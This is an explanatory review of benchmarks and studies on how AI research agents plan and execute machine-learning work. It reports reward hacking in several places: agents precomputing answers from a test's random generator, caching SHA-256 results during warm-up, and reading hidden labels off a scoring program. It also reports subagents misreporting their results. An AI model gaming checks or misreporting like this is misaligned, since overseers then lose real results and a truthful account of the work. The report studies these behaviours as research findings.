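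Noisy measurement may partly explain the low Feedback Control scores in model development. The task on maths questions with pictures is graded on 100 questions, so if the expert's solution gained ten percentage points, one question would move the score by 0.1, ten times the drop that counts as a setback. One overlong training run can also reduce the score to zero, because that is the penalty for losing general accuracy. Xu and colleagues checked that repeated runs of the expert's solution gave stable results, but that is a weaker test than checking stability across the agent's many half-finished models.

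DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the best example of why the runs need to be examined as well as the final scores. Its best versions averaged 0.623, ahead of LongCat-2.0 (0.575) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 Code (0.573). It then spoiled or lost those solutions, keeping only 80% of its best result, so its final score of 0.502 was the lowest of the seven.

### Erasing an agent's memory halfway

Li and colleagues next tested whether an agent uses what it has learned during a run. They stopped runs on 32 tasks near the midpoint and made two copies of each. One copy continued as normal, while the other restarted with the same program but without the earlier conversation, notes or code comments. They then compared the scores of the next version each copy produced, because an agent with more time might relearn what it had lost.

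Memory helped six of the seven models. The average gain ranged from −0.013 for Kimi to +0.145 for LongCat-2.0, and Claude Opus 4.7 gained 0.036. Kimi's average is negative because in a few runs the copy with its memory saved unfinished work that scored zero. Kimi still did better with its memory on 17 tasks and worse on 10.

If agents kept trying things without learning from the results, losing the record would barely affect their performance. So the common explanation of the RE-Bench result, that people adapt during a long attempt and agents do not, is too strong for these models, at least over a few hours and when they have a score to guide them.

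The agents remembered a mixture of strategy and execution. On a sorting task, GPT-5.5 had already learned that one standard method scored badly, which is strategic knowledge because it concerns what not to try. The copy without memory went straight back to that method. On an image-model task, LongCat-2.0 remembered training settings that it had already tuned, which is closer to execution. The copy without memory had to search for settings again and settled on worse ones. Some of the gain may also come from not having to start over, since an agent with no comments to guide it must first work out what its own program does.

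Li and colleagues suggest that weaker models rely more on experience because they are worse at finding good solutions without it. It could equally be that Opus 4.7 was closer to the top of the scale by the midpoint and had less room to improve.

Memory sometimes hurt performance. On a cryptography task, DeepSeek had tried the stronger algorithm, found it slow and dropped it. A copy with this attempt in memory stayed with a weaker method, and a copy without it overtook the first by trying the stronger algorithm again and implementing it correctly. DeepSeek's original mistake is hard to classify as one of strategy or execution, because a poor implementation led it to reject the better approach.

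### Lessons carried between tasks

In a related experiment, each model wrote a short file of lessons from its best run on one task in each category, then used that file in three new attempts at other tasks in the same category (19 tasks in total). The average score rose by 0.093 for DeepSeek, 0.063 for GPT-5.5 and 0.040 for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It barely changed for Opus 4.7 (+0.001) and fell for Gemini (−0.017) and LongCat-2.0 (−0.021). LongCat-2.0 had benefited most from its memory within a task, so benefiting from experience within a task doesn't guarantee benefiting from it on other tasks.

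DeepSeek's gain seems to come almost entirely from avoiding scores of zero. Its lessons emphasized checking the task's constraints, verifying results and going back to an earlier version when something broke. Without the lessons, 13 of its 57 runs scored zero, and with them none did. If those 13 runs had typically scored 0.4, that would account for the whole gain.

Opus 4.7 learned on one task that storing earlier results saved time. It then spent six rounds applying this to a task where almost every input was new, so storing results only slowed the program down. On a task about speeding up SHA-256, a standard way of computing a short fingerprint of a file, Gemini learned to compute the answer during the warm-up and return the stored copy during the timed run. Its best score rose by 0.620, but the computation was no faster.

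A model's own written lessons helped more than the complete files from the earlier task or another model's lessons. Across Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, a model's own lessons added 0.035 on average, whereas access to the complete files changed the score by −0.007. Li and colleagues did not rerun the agents without lessons, so some of the gain might have been luck in the new attempts, but the attempts with the complete files were also new and showed no gain. Lessons from another model did worse than no lessons. GLM gained 0.040 with its own lessons and lost 0.012 with LongCat's.

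### Whether a prompt can supply strategy

Li and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 improve the scaffold. In each of four rounds, it read what LongCat-2.0 had done on three system-optimization tasks, then rewrote parts of the instructions and the software around the model. The resulting scaffold told the agent to work out what the verifier rewards, to try one larger change to the program's structure when the score stopped rising, and to protect its best version from late mistakes. After every five saved versions, the software prompted the agent to check whether it had stalled.

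On a task about routing requests between tools, LongCat-2.0 had been refining a Python program. After one of these reminders, it rewrote the program in C, a much faster language, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The model evidently already knew how to do this and may only have needed prompting.

The average gains were smaller:

| Where the new scaffold ran | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
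| The three tasks used to develop it | +0.12 |
| Other system-optimization tasks, same model | +0.06 |
| System-optimization tasks with GPT-5.5 | +0.03 |
| Other kinds of task | No clear gain |

This is decent evidence that a person or a program can prompt an agent to reconsider, but weaker evidence that prompting can replace strategy. The three instructions were given together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the reminder and how much from protecting the best version. The jump from 0.37 to 0.68 comes from one run, and LongCat-2.0 might have switched to C anyway. The advice to try something bigger after a plateau had no measurable effect outside system optimization. In system optimization, the larger change is often obvious, such as a faster language or a better data structure. In model development, the agent has to work out which larger change is worth several hours of training,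 and a reminder doesn't help with that.

Persistence may be easier to prompt than choice of direction. When Xu and colleagues ran four models in a scaffold with instructions not to submit at the first pass and to keep optimizing, two of the weaker models gained 0.13 and 0.20 over the standard scaffold, while GPT-5.4 lost 0.03. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.21 in a minimal scaffold and 0.64 in the persistent one. However, the scaffolds also differed in other ways.

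Agents don't always use their full time budget, even when instructed to. The example task that Li and colleagues reproduce includes instructions to make full use of the time and not to stop at the first improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 averaged only 66 and 70 minutes per task, although the shortest budget was two hours.

Swapping one mature scaffold for another made much less difference. Li and colleagues ran Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code each in Claude Code, in the open-source scaffold OpenCode, and in its developer's own scaffold. The best score from three runs never changed by more than 0.035, and the models' ranking stayed the same. The average score improved by up to 0.055 for Kimi and 0.019 for GPT-5.5, so the main effect was to make runs more consistent. Scores on particular kinds of task shifted more, in both directions. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 rose from 0.584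 to 0.650 on system optimization and fell from 0.493 to 0.394 on CUDA.

### Novel solutions and exploits

Agents can score well by assembling known techniques, so Li and colleagues examined how often they do anything else. They took the best of three solutions for each model and task, which gave 252 solutions, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort them into eight categories. They then checked by hand every solution it marked as novel.

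Only three solutions (1.2%) held up as novel approaches. The largest group, with 111 solutions (44%), stacked several established optimizations on a standard method. Another 16 (6.3%) exploited the evaluation, eight of them from GPT-5.5. In one task, the agent had to compute the number of edits separating each of a million pairs of words. Claude worked out how the test program generated its random pairs, calculated every answer in advance and looked them up when the timing started, scoring 1.0.

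The novel solutions came from GLM, Kimi and LongCat, not from the models with the highest scores. When asked to predict the next frame of a video, for example, Kimi rebuilt the task around estimating how each part of the picture moves. The techniques were familiar, but applying them this way was not standard for the task.

There are reasons to expect a count as low as three out of 252. The judge's instructions were to choose an ordinary category when in doubt. People checked the solutions that the judge called novel but apparently not the others, so their checks could only lower the count. More importantly, most of these tasks have a good textbook solution, such as the standard method for writing a fast search program, and using a known method where it works isn't poor strategy. Li and colleagues also don't report how many of the experts' own solutions would count as novel. MLS-Bench asks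 for new methods, so it is a better test of whether agents can devise them.

The count of exploits has the opposite bias. Exploits raise scores, so picking the best of three runs selects for them, and an average run probably has fewer. Exploits can also raise the process scores. An agent that finds a way to cheat in its second version gets an excellent Framing score, because the rules treat any rise in the task score as evidence of a good direction.

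*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) scores the logs of research agents by how well they connect hypotheses, experiments and evidence, without a reference answer. It found that only 16% to 29% of the improvements claimed by agents were real. An agent could have near-perfect Execution, as Li and colleagues define it, while most of its conclusions were wrong.

### FML-bench: the same execution with different search rules

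*FML-bench* gives every agent the same execution system, so it doesn't need to score execution. In each of its 18 tasks, an agent tries to improve an established method in an area such as privacy, fairness or learning from few labels. The agent describes a change in words, one call to a shared code editor implements it, and shared software runs the code and returns a validation score. Every agent gets 100 such steps and uses GPT-5.4, so any difference between agents should come from how they generate ideas, what they remember and which earlier result they build on.

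Six agents each ran three times on every task, for 324 runs in total. They included AIDE and AIRA, the tree-search agent that Toledo and colleagues built for MLE-bench. A seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, came later. The improvement in the table is the gain over the starting method divided by the difference between the best and worst possible scores. An agent's win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons it won against other agents.

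| Agent | How it searches | Average improvement | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Greedy, then several branches once progress stalls | 0.208 | 58.6% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with a written journal | 0.193 | 56.2% |
| Autoresearch | Greedy: keeps a change only if the score improves | 0.192 | 56.2% |
| AIDE | Improves the best of several drafts and repairs failed ones | 0.178 | 49.4% |
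| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary | 0.151 | 52.8% |
| The AI Scientist v1 | A batch of separate ideas, tried one at a time | 0.132 | 40.4% |
| AIRA | Tree search that favours neglected branches | 0.132 | 28.4% |

Search rules matter, since the top agents improved on the starting methods about 45% more than the bottom ones. More elaborate rules did not reliably help. Autoresearch, a very simple program by Andrej Karpathy, tied with a four-stage tree search, and AIRA's more theoretically grounded tree search came last.

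These averages depend heavily on a few tasks. On the privacy task, which involves hiding which examples a model was trained on, The AI Scientist v2, Autoresearch and AIDE improved by about 0.5, while the other three improved by almost nothing. This task and one on learning new classes without forgetting old ones account for about two-thirds of the gap between The AI Scientist v2 and AIRA. Without the privacy task, OpenEvolve would match AIDE. Results from the same search rule can also vary widely between runs. On the forgetting task, The AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.349 over three runs, and its best run reached 0.727.

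*FML-bench* offers an explanation for the tie at the top. On some tasks many small changes help, and greedy search finds them quickly. On others nearly every change fails, and greedy search gets stuck because it discards any change that doesn't help immediately. Autoresearch ranks first on the half of the 18 tasks where the agents found improvements most easily (0.349), and sixth of seven on the other half (0.035).

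AdaptiveSearch tests this idea. It starts as a greedy search and, if the score has barely risen over the last 50 steps, branches out from up to three of its best versions. Each branch must begin with a different kind of idea, and changing settings doesn't count. AdaptiveSearch came second on the easy tasks and first on the hard ones. The rule is much like the one Opus 4.8 wrote for LongCat-2.0. Two groups arrived at it separately, which is some reason to take it seriously.

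The evidence is weaker than the ranking suggests. The lead over the next agent is 0.015, which is small compared with the variation between runs. The split into easy and hard tasks is based on the agents' own results, so it couldn't have predicted them. AdaptiveSearch also had a small advantage because it judged whether a branch had stayed too close to the starting program by using the greatest distance any agent had reached on that task in the main experiment. That number wouldn't be available for a new task.

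### What the 12 behavioural measures showed

*FML-bench* also computes 12 measures of how each run went, from the number of tokens used to the range of programs tried. To compare programs, it uses a model that turns code into a list of numbers, so that programs with similar structure are close together. One measure is how far a run got from the starting program, and another is whether its changes were mostly along one line or in many directions.

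Four of the 12 had a statistically significant correlation with the final improvement:

| Measure | Correlation, all tasks | Easy half | Hard half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the best score so far, over all steps | +0.78 | +0.83 | +0.59 |
| Step of the first improvement | −0.29 | −0.44 | +0.02 |
| Greatest distance from the starting program | +0.12 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Scatter of directions | −0.14 | −0.12 | −0.07 |

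The strongest measure is almost the same as Solution Framing. Both average the best score so far over a run, so both partly include the result they are meant to predict, as *FML-bench* acknowledges for its own version. On the next strongest measure, runs that improved early finished higher, but only on the easy half.

The study concludes that successful agents go far from the starting program in a focused direction. I would not rely on this conclusion, because it rests on two weak correlations. The study tested 12 measures at once, so one or two such correlations are likely to look significant by chance. Both also weaken when the easy and hard tasks are analyzed separately, so differences between tasks could have produced them.

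In *FML-bench*, none of token count, time taken or variety of solutions predicted improvement. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' finding that persistent agents do better, because every agent in *FML-bench* had to take 100 steps and could not quit early. Persistence seems to matter a great deal when the model decides when to stop, but extra tokens and time seem to matter little when software fixes the number of steps.

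The share of steps that produced a valid result, the closest measure here to Execution, didn't predict success either. Of the original six agents, The AI Scientist v2 had the lowest share (73%) but the highest improvement, while AIDE had the highest share (89%) and ranked third in improvement. All six used the same model and editor, so these differences must come largely from the changes the agents requested. Larger changes break more often, so an agent that makes only safe changes will look like a more reliable engineer.

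One person on the team also labelled the cause of every failed step. For some agents, the usual cause was an experiment that ran past its time limit. The code may have been good, and the mistake was choosing an experiment too big to finish in time. Counting failed steps classes this strategy mistake as poor execution.

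## Improving a fixed metric compared with inventing a method

Agents outperform people on some research tasks and trail them on others. In 2026, agents beat human results in a public contest on training small models, on an open problem in AI safety, and in correcting seven kinds of misbehaviour in language models. In each case, people had already defined a score for the problem, and the agents could make a great many attempts. MLS-Bench also gives agents a score, but it allows few attempts and requires new methods that work in several settings. Agents still trail the best known human methods on that benchmark.

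### Three cases in which agents did better than people

Keller Jordan runs the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. In one track, entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and the winner is whoever reduces the model's error to a set level in the fewest training steps. Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, ran two agents on this track over two weeks and reported on the work in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). The agents were Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7.

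Weak-to-strong supervision means training a strong model using only the labels that a weaker model supplies. It stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to work on it at Anthropic. They measure success by the share of a performance gap that the strong model recovers:

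(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the student is the strong model, the teacher is the weak one, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents train ten bad behaviours out of small models, such as deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method the agents proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and a separate program then scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks.

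| | NanoGPT speedrun | Weak-to-strong supervision | Alignment failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the metric | The contest's organizer | The researchers | The researchers |
| Who chose the starting directions | The agents, who could read human entries | The researchers, who gave each agent a different broad direction | The agents, after reading a survey of published methods |
| Trials | About 10,000 training runs | Unlimited submissions over 800 agent-hours | About 150 scored methods per failure |
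| Human comparison | The best human entry at the time | Two researchers tuning four known methods for seven days | 30 ideas from 28 researchers, on seven of the ten failures |
| Result | 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for people | 0.97 of the gap recovered, against 0.23 for people | The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven |

### How fair the human comparisons were

On the speedrun, the agents built heavily on the human entries they were competing against. Contra-Muon, an important part of Claude's best recipe, came from a human contributor's public submission, which Claude found only because a restart made it check for new entries. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline.

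People also stepped in about 100 times, mostly just to check on progress, but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent. Claude kept stopping to ask for directions, although it was instructed to carry on, and it sat idle for about 22 hours of its first session. Codex almost never stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, describes a stricter test with 153 runs, 18 models and no internet access. The software restated the goal whenever a model got stuck. Claude Fable 5 reduced the step count from 3,290 to 2,726 in nearly nine days, when the best human claim was 2,600. It therefore achieved 82% of the reduction claimed by humans without seeing their entries. GPT-5.5 reached only 3,234, although in May it had reached 2,950 with access to human entries and Claude's earlier work. Its August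 run lasted little more than a day, so the loss of access explains only part of the difference.

These are also the cases that people chose to publish. METR (2026) cautioned in July that reports of AI contributions to such problems favour successes, and that it is hard to compare the size of the contributions with human effort.

The weak-to-strong study compared agents that could invent methods with people who were tuning existing ones. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked and use the scores as a guide. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The agents' best method did work on two other datasets after some retuning, so the result was not just an exploit. But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it gained only half a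 point, which was within the noise.

Chen and colleagues say that theirs is not a direct comparison. Each researcher had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after a test, whereas an agent that scored zero could try again. The lack of revision was a severe handicap because the overall score is the geometric mean of the improvements on each benchmark, so a method that helps on two benchmarks and does nothing on the third scores zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities.

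The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scores. If the methods were equally good and the noise followed a bell curve, picking the best score would make the figure about 2.6 standard deviations too high. This selection effect can't explain the whole result, because the top-ranked method for every failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw.

### Whether people need to choose the direction

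Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 454* that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role people had played in the weak-to-strong result. Wen and colleagues had some evidence that this role mattered. A second team of nine agents, which they ran without assigned directions, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. Its agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own predictions.

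Chen and colleagues tested the same role four months later and found that it didn't matter. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's written idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups reached similar scores. In a separate test on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful), Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas. The agents explored more widely at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods, and the final result was no better.

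Both findings may be right, because the two experiments gave the agents different kinds of help. Wen and colleagues assigned broad directions that kept the agents apart, whereas Chen and colleagues supplied one detailed method that the agents were free to abandon. Wen and colleagues got much worse results when they gave agents specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. The later experiment also used a newer model, which may have needed less guidance.

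Agents in both groups of Chen and colleagues' comparison still received human ideas, because every run began with a survey of published research. When the researchers removed the survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the safety gap on one failure, down from 29.4%. This was a single run, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The comparison shows that one more idea from an experienced researcher adds little for an agent that has read the literature.

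People also chose the benchmarks, and that choice mattered a lot. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on one benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model is reading), the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so it barely helped on one and made the model worse on the other.

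### Post-training with a ten-hour limit

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. The agent gets a small raw model, a benchmark to improve it on, one GPU and ten hours. It may search the web but gets no data or starter code. Pairing four raw models with seven benchmarks gives 28 tasks.

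The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, averaged 23.2%. The untrained models scored 7.5%, and the versions that their developers had post-trained scored 51.1%. These averages give each benchmark a weight of one divided by the gap between the untrained and official scores. The agent therefore closed 36% of the gap on average, but the share varied enormously by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Agent | Official | Share of gap closed |
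|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 89% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% | 61% |
| School maths | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% | 31% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% | 28% |
| Coding | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% | 20% |
| Competition maths | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% | 12% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% | 9% |

Function calling means writing a correctly formatted request to software, which a small model can learn quickly from examples. The science result is weaker than it looks, because the questions are multiple choice and guessing would score 25%. The agent probably taught the models the right answer format and little science.

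Agents sometimes beat the official models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma 3 to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But the agent averaged only 30.8% on function calling across the four models, so this was an unusually good run. Developers have the advantage of spending thousands of GPU-hours on the official versions, but they train them for many purposes at once, while the agent had a single target.

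Rank and colleagues also print a condensed log of a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 planned poorly. The agent had a ten-hour budget but chose a training run that would have taken nearly 15 hours. The run timed out after almost six hours, and the agent then cut the data by nine-tenths and raised the model's coding score from 0% to 37.3%. The code worked, and the agent recovered sensibly, but a short calculation beforehand would have saved more than half of its time.

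According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), other teams have since improved scores by building more of this planning into the scaffold. One system, AutoTrainess, has explicit steps for planning, data preparation, training and evaluation. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes these steps as incorporating human expertise in training models.

### Inventing methods in MLS-Bench

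In the speedrun and PostTrainBench, any change that raises the score counts. MLS-Bench, by Lyu and colleagues, instead requires a new method that works in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. Its 140 tasks are each limited to one component and span 12 domains, including language models, robotics and weather forecasting.

Lyu and colleagues set a score of 0 at the weakest known method they supply and 50 at the strongest. If the known methods ranged from 60% to 80% accuracy, a new method with 90% accuracy would score 75. The task score is the geometric mean over the settings, so a method that scores 75, 75 and 10 in three settings gets 38, less than a known method that scores 50 in all three.

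Lyu and colleagues also try to ensure that success would carry over to larger experiments. They shrink an experiment only if the known methods still rank in their published order. On tasks where the agent could change the model's size, they cap that size, because some agents had beaten the human methods simply by using a bigger model.

Each agent can take up to 20 actions, including three tests. The table compares its first test with its final submission:

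| Agent or comparison | First test | Final submission | Domains where it beat the best human methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human methods | | 42.6 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 | 2 of 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 | 3 of 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 | 1 of 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 | 0 of 12 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 | 0 of 12 |

The human methods average less than 50 because no single method is best on every measure. The agents had the full code of these methods and still usually scored lower. They did best against the human methods in optimization, the subject of the speedrun track, where three of the five agents beat the human score.

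The human methods are the best results of whole research communities, while each agent had three tests, so an average below the human score is not surprising. When Lyu and colleagues let Gemini 3.1 Pro sample more ideas or run more rounds, its best score on simpler tasks rose but soon levelled off. On a harder deep-learning task, it never reached the human score. They also tried an evolutionary search that had access to only two of the three settings. Scores on those two held steady or improved, while the score on the hidden setting fell.

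### Tuning, inventing and planning

Lyu and colleagues compared tuning with invention by giving agents the same tasks with two prompts, one asking for engineering improvements and the other for a scientific innovation. The weaker models did better with the engineering prompt, especially after several rounds. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed.

This shows that tuning is easier than inventing only for the weaker models. It doesn't show that the two strongest are equally good at both, since they may do much the same thing whatever the prompt asks for. The experts who read the submissions said Opus 4.6 favoured careful tuning over redesign, even when the task called for a new method. They found that agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. When an agent did propose something new, it usually didn't explain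 why it should work.

Lyu and colleagues also tested planning directly on five tasks about training language models. Agents normally get three full-size training runs, but here they could divide the computing time of the first two among up to 20 tests with smaller models or shorter runs. A good researcher should benefit, because small tests can rule out bad ideas before a full-size run. GPT-5.4 was the only one of five agents that improved. Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot of computing time, at an accelerating rate, and finished with a lower score than before.

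The agents did worse when they had more decisions to make, which is more direct evidence of weak strategy than most scores in this field. However, no human researchers tried the same version, and anyone testing on small models can draw the wrong conclusions about what will work in larger ones. Web search, detailed explanations of the known methods and background theory brought modest gains, no larger than those from a few more rounds of testing.

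### How varied the agents' ideas are

If many agents arrive at the same ideas, running more of them adds less than it seems to. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), Tang and Yang had agents generate ideas from shared sets of papers across many fields of science. The ideas were coherent and grounded in the literature, but as a group they did not appear to extend the research frontier much. The study covered only proposals, so it doesn't show whether any would have worked. The shared starting papers may account for some of the overlap.

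Chen and colleagues saw a similar narrowing in agents that did run experiments. For the problem of models giving in to users' false beliefs, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic approach, which came from a well-known paper. Li and colleagues had also judged only three of 252 solutions novel.

It is less clear that people would have done better. Chen and colleagues had language models rate the novelty of the agents' winning methods and of human researchers' ideas for two failures. The agents scored 39 and 42 out of 100, and the humans 36 and 41. When the software rejected proposals that a judge found too predictable, the winning methods' novelty ratings rose to 64 and 66, and their benchmark scores matched or beat the earlier ones. In a separate behavioural test, one of the new methods did much better than its predecessor and the other did worse. So agents can produce less predictable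 ideas when forced to, at least as judged by a model. The failed novelty check on the speedrun is a reason to doubt that those ideas would work everywhere.

### Whether fast search replaces strategy

The agents may have succeeded because fast search with a verifier makes strategy unnecessary, since an agent loses only half an hour on a poor idea. Wen and colleagues suggest that research may need diversity more than taste. Their agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

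The August speedrun is evidence against this, because the agents' search strategy made a large difference. Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models came up with similar ideas, but the strong ones tested them better. The strong models reran experiments with borderline results before deciding, returned to rejected ideas after the recipe changed, and removed components that no longer helped. Weaker models dropped whole families of ideas after one unlucky run. Some of the difference came from execution, as when Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own bugs. But deciding whether a small gain is real and what to retest is strategy, and a verifier doesn't make those decisions for the agent.

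The alternative explanation, that search works only where people have already made the strategic choices, is closer to the truth but gives people too much credit for the choice of ideas. In the alignment experiment, agents did as well with their own starting points as with those of experienced researchers. People contributed the choice of problem and a set of benchmarks broad enough to make a high score meaningful. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in this research to move from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. On questions that have no agreed metric, agents would have to design the evaluations too.

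Slow trials would make early choices matter more, as in the larger Kaggle competitions. Chen and colleagues warn that some alignment failures may appear only after a model has worked for days. If each trial took a day, five agents working for 48 hours could test ten methods instead of 150.

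## Whole research projects graded by researchers

When a research question has no agreed metric, an expert has to judge the work. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use for each of two machine learning questions. It did all of the engineering with almost no human help, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents failed mostly at strategy. They dropped promising ideas after weak tests and never rethought the project when their own reviewers kept rejecting it.

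### Two questions without published answers

For their shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues used two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Each paper's authors wrote a brief on its central question without hinting at promising approaches, advised on the budget, and later reviewed the agent's paper on a conference-style form. The agent could not look up the answer or remember it from training, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

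The first question, from a team at the UK AI Security Institute, is about personas, a language model's stable personality traits. Training a model to be more cheerful changes its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and researchers can treat that change as a direction to add, subtract or combine with others. The agent had to find a way to shift behaviour by changing weights, provide evidence about whether the shifts are independent, and run a test on a behaviour it had not trained.

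The second question concerns TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. TabPFN gives no warning when new data stop resembling the examples it was given. The brief required an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly, and that works without the correct answers. The alarm also had to use some property specific to this kind of model.

The agent worked in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, with a Linux machine, web access and rented GPUs. It could check its spending and the clock at any time, and it could start subagents (copies of the model, each with a fresh context). It could also send drafts to several AI reviewers, including a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a review form. The scaffold's instructions were to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient.

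People stepped in three times. They fixed a bug in OpenClaw, asked for a more readable rewrite, and extended the 120-hour deadline by 24 hours because both agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewers rated below acceptance.

### The verdicts

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
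| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, objected mainly to the agent's choices. It picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without giving a reason. It also trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, which is close to circular. The paper's own headline result was that changing weights was no better than an existing method of steering a model when both had the same capacity.

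The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The paper also proposed a simpler alarm, which Nguyen judged to be either a copy of one published method or a fraction of another. That alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

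### What the agents did well

Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators about the likely outcome. Nine of the eleven who answered the question about errors expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve. This did not happen. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced typeset papers. The OpenClaw bug was the only technical obstacle that required human help.

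The agents' opening hypotheses also resembled those the human authors started with, and both reviewers thought them reasonable. Training a model on narrow examples of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, but one agent found that training it only on the *style* of such a model did not have this effect. Africa considered this result significant. Nguyen said that the signals the TabPFN agent rejected do fail in his experience.

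The collaborators were also too pessimistic about the agents' honesty. Seven of eleven expected selective reporting, but the logs contained no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in their papers. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case.

### How the runs went

The TabPFN run shows how early an agent can settle the outcome of a six-day project. The hours below count from the start:

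| Time | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| By hour 14 | Rejected six different approaches |
| Day 2 | Committed to a paper with a negative result, 40 hours earlier than it had planned |
| Afterwards | Fixed four GPU machines that kept crashing |
| | Sent a first draft to AI reviewers, then went through ten rounds of revision, each ending in a "Weak Reject" |
| | Saw a test on a second model seem to reverse its finding, checked the statistics and found an error |
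| Hour 116½ | Declared the work finished |
| Hour 119 | Received another 24 hours |
| Hour 142 | Submitted the final draft, with 59% of its model budget unspent |

The agent had more than 100 hours left when it rejected the sixth approach, and it never changed its approach again. Most of its later work was competent. For example, it checked the surprising reversal, showing the same kind of care as the strong models in the speedrun.

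The Personas agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring and comparing three methods. It tested the first, saw some positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours. It mainly wanted to show that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviour, but dropped that claim when an early test found no effect. It then devoted a lot of resources to showing that the negative finding held across models of several sizes.

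The agent's first blind AI review gave the draft 3 out of 10. The agent responded with stronger experiments, including a fair comparison with a rival method, and that comparison overturned the paper's headline claim. The agent made the boldest decision in either run, trying one new method, only after a person had extended the deadline by 24 hours. The new method failed a nine-hour test on three GPUs, and the agent recorded the failure and stopped.

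### Five failure modes

Kirgis and colleagues sort the failures into five kinds. Most are failures of strategy by this report's definition, but not all:

| Failure | Example | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what a publishable paper needs | Relying on small, hand-picked or artificial data | Strategy |
| Uncreative responses to problems in the design | Adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiment | Strategy |
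| Failure to backtrack | Never restarting after repeated rejections | Strategy |
| Poor awareness of resources | Finishing with most of the budget unspent | Strategy |
| Instruction drift | Breaking the page limit and skipping a required review | Execution |

The agents gave up on ideas too early and also failed to backtrack, because each time they rejected an idea, they moved to a smaller claim instead of starting over. Africa noticed that each idea the agent gave up was followed by a more limited and duller one.

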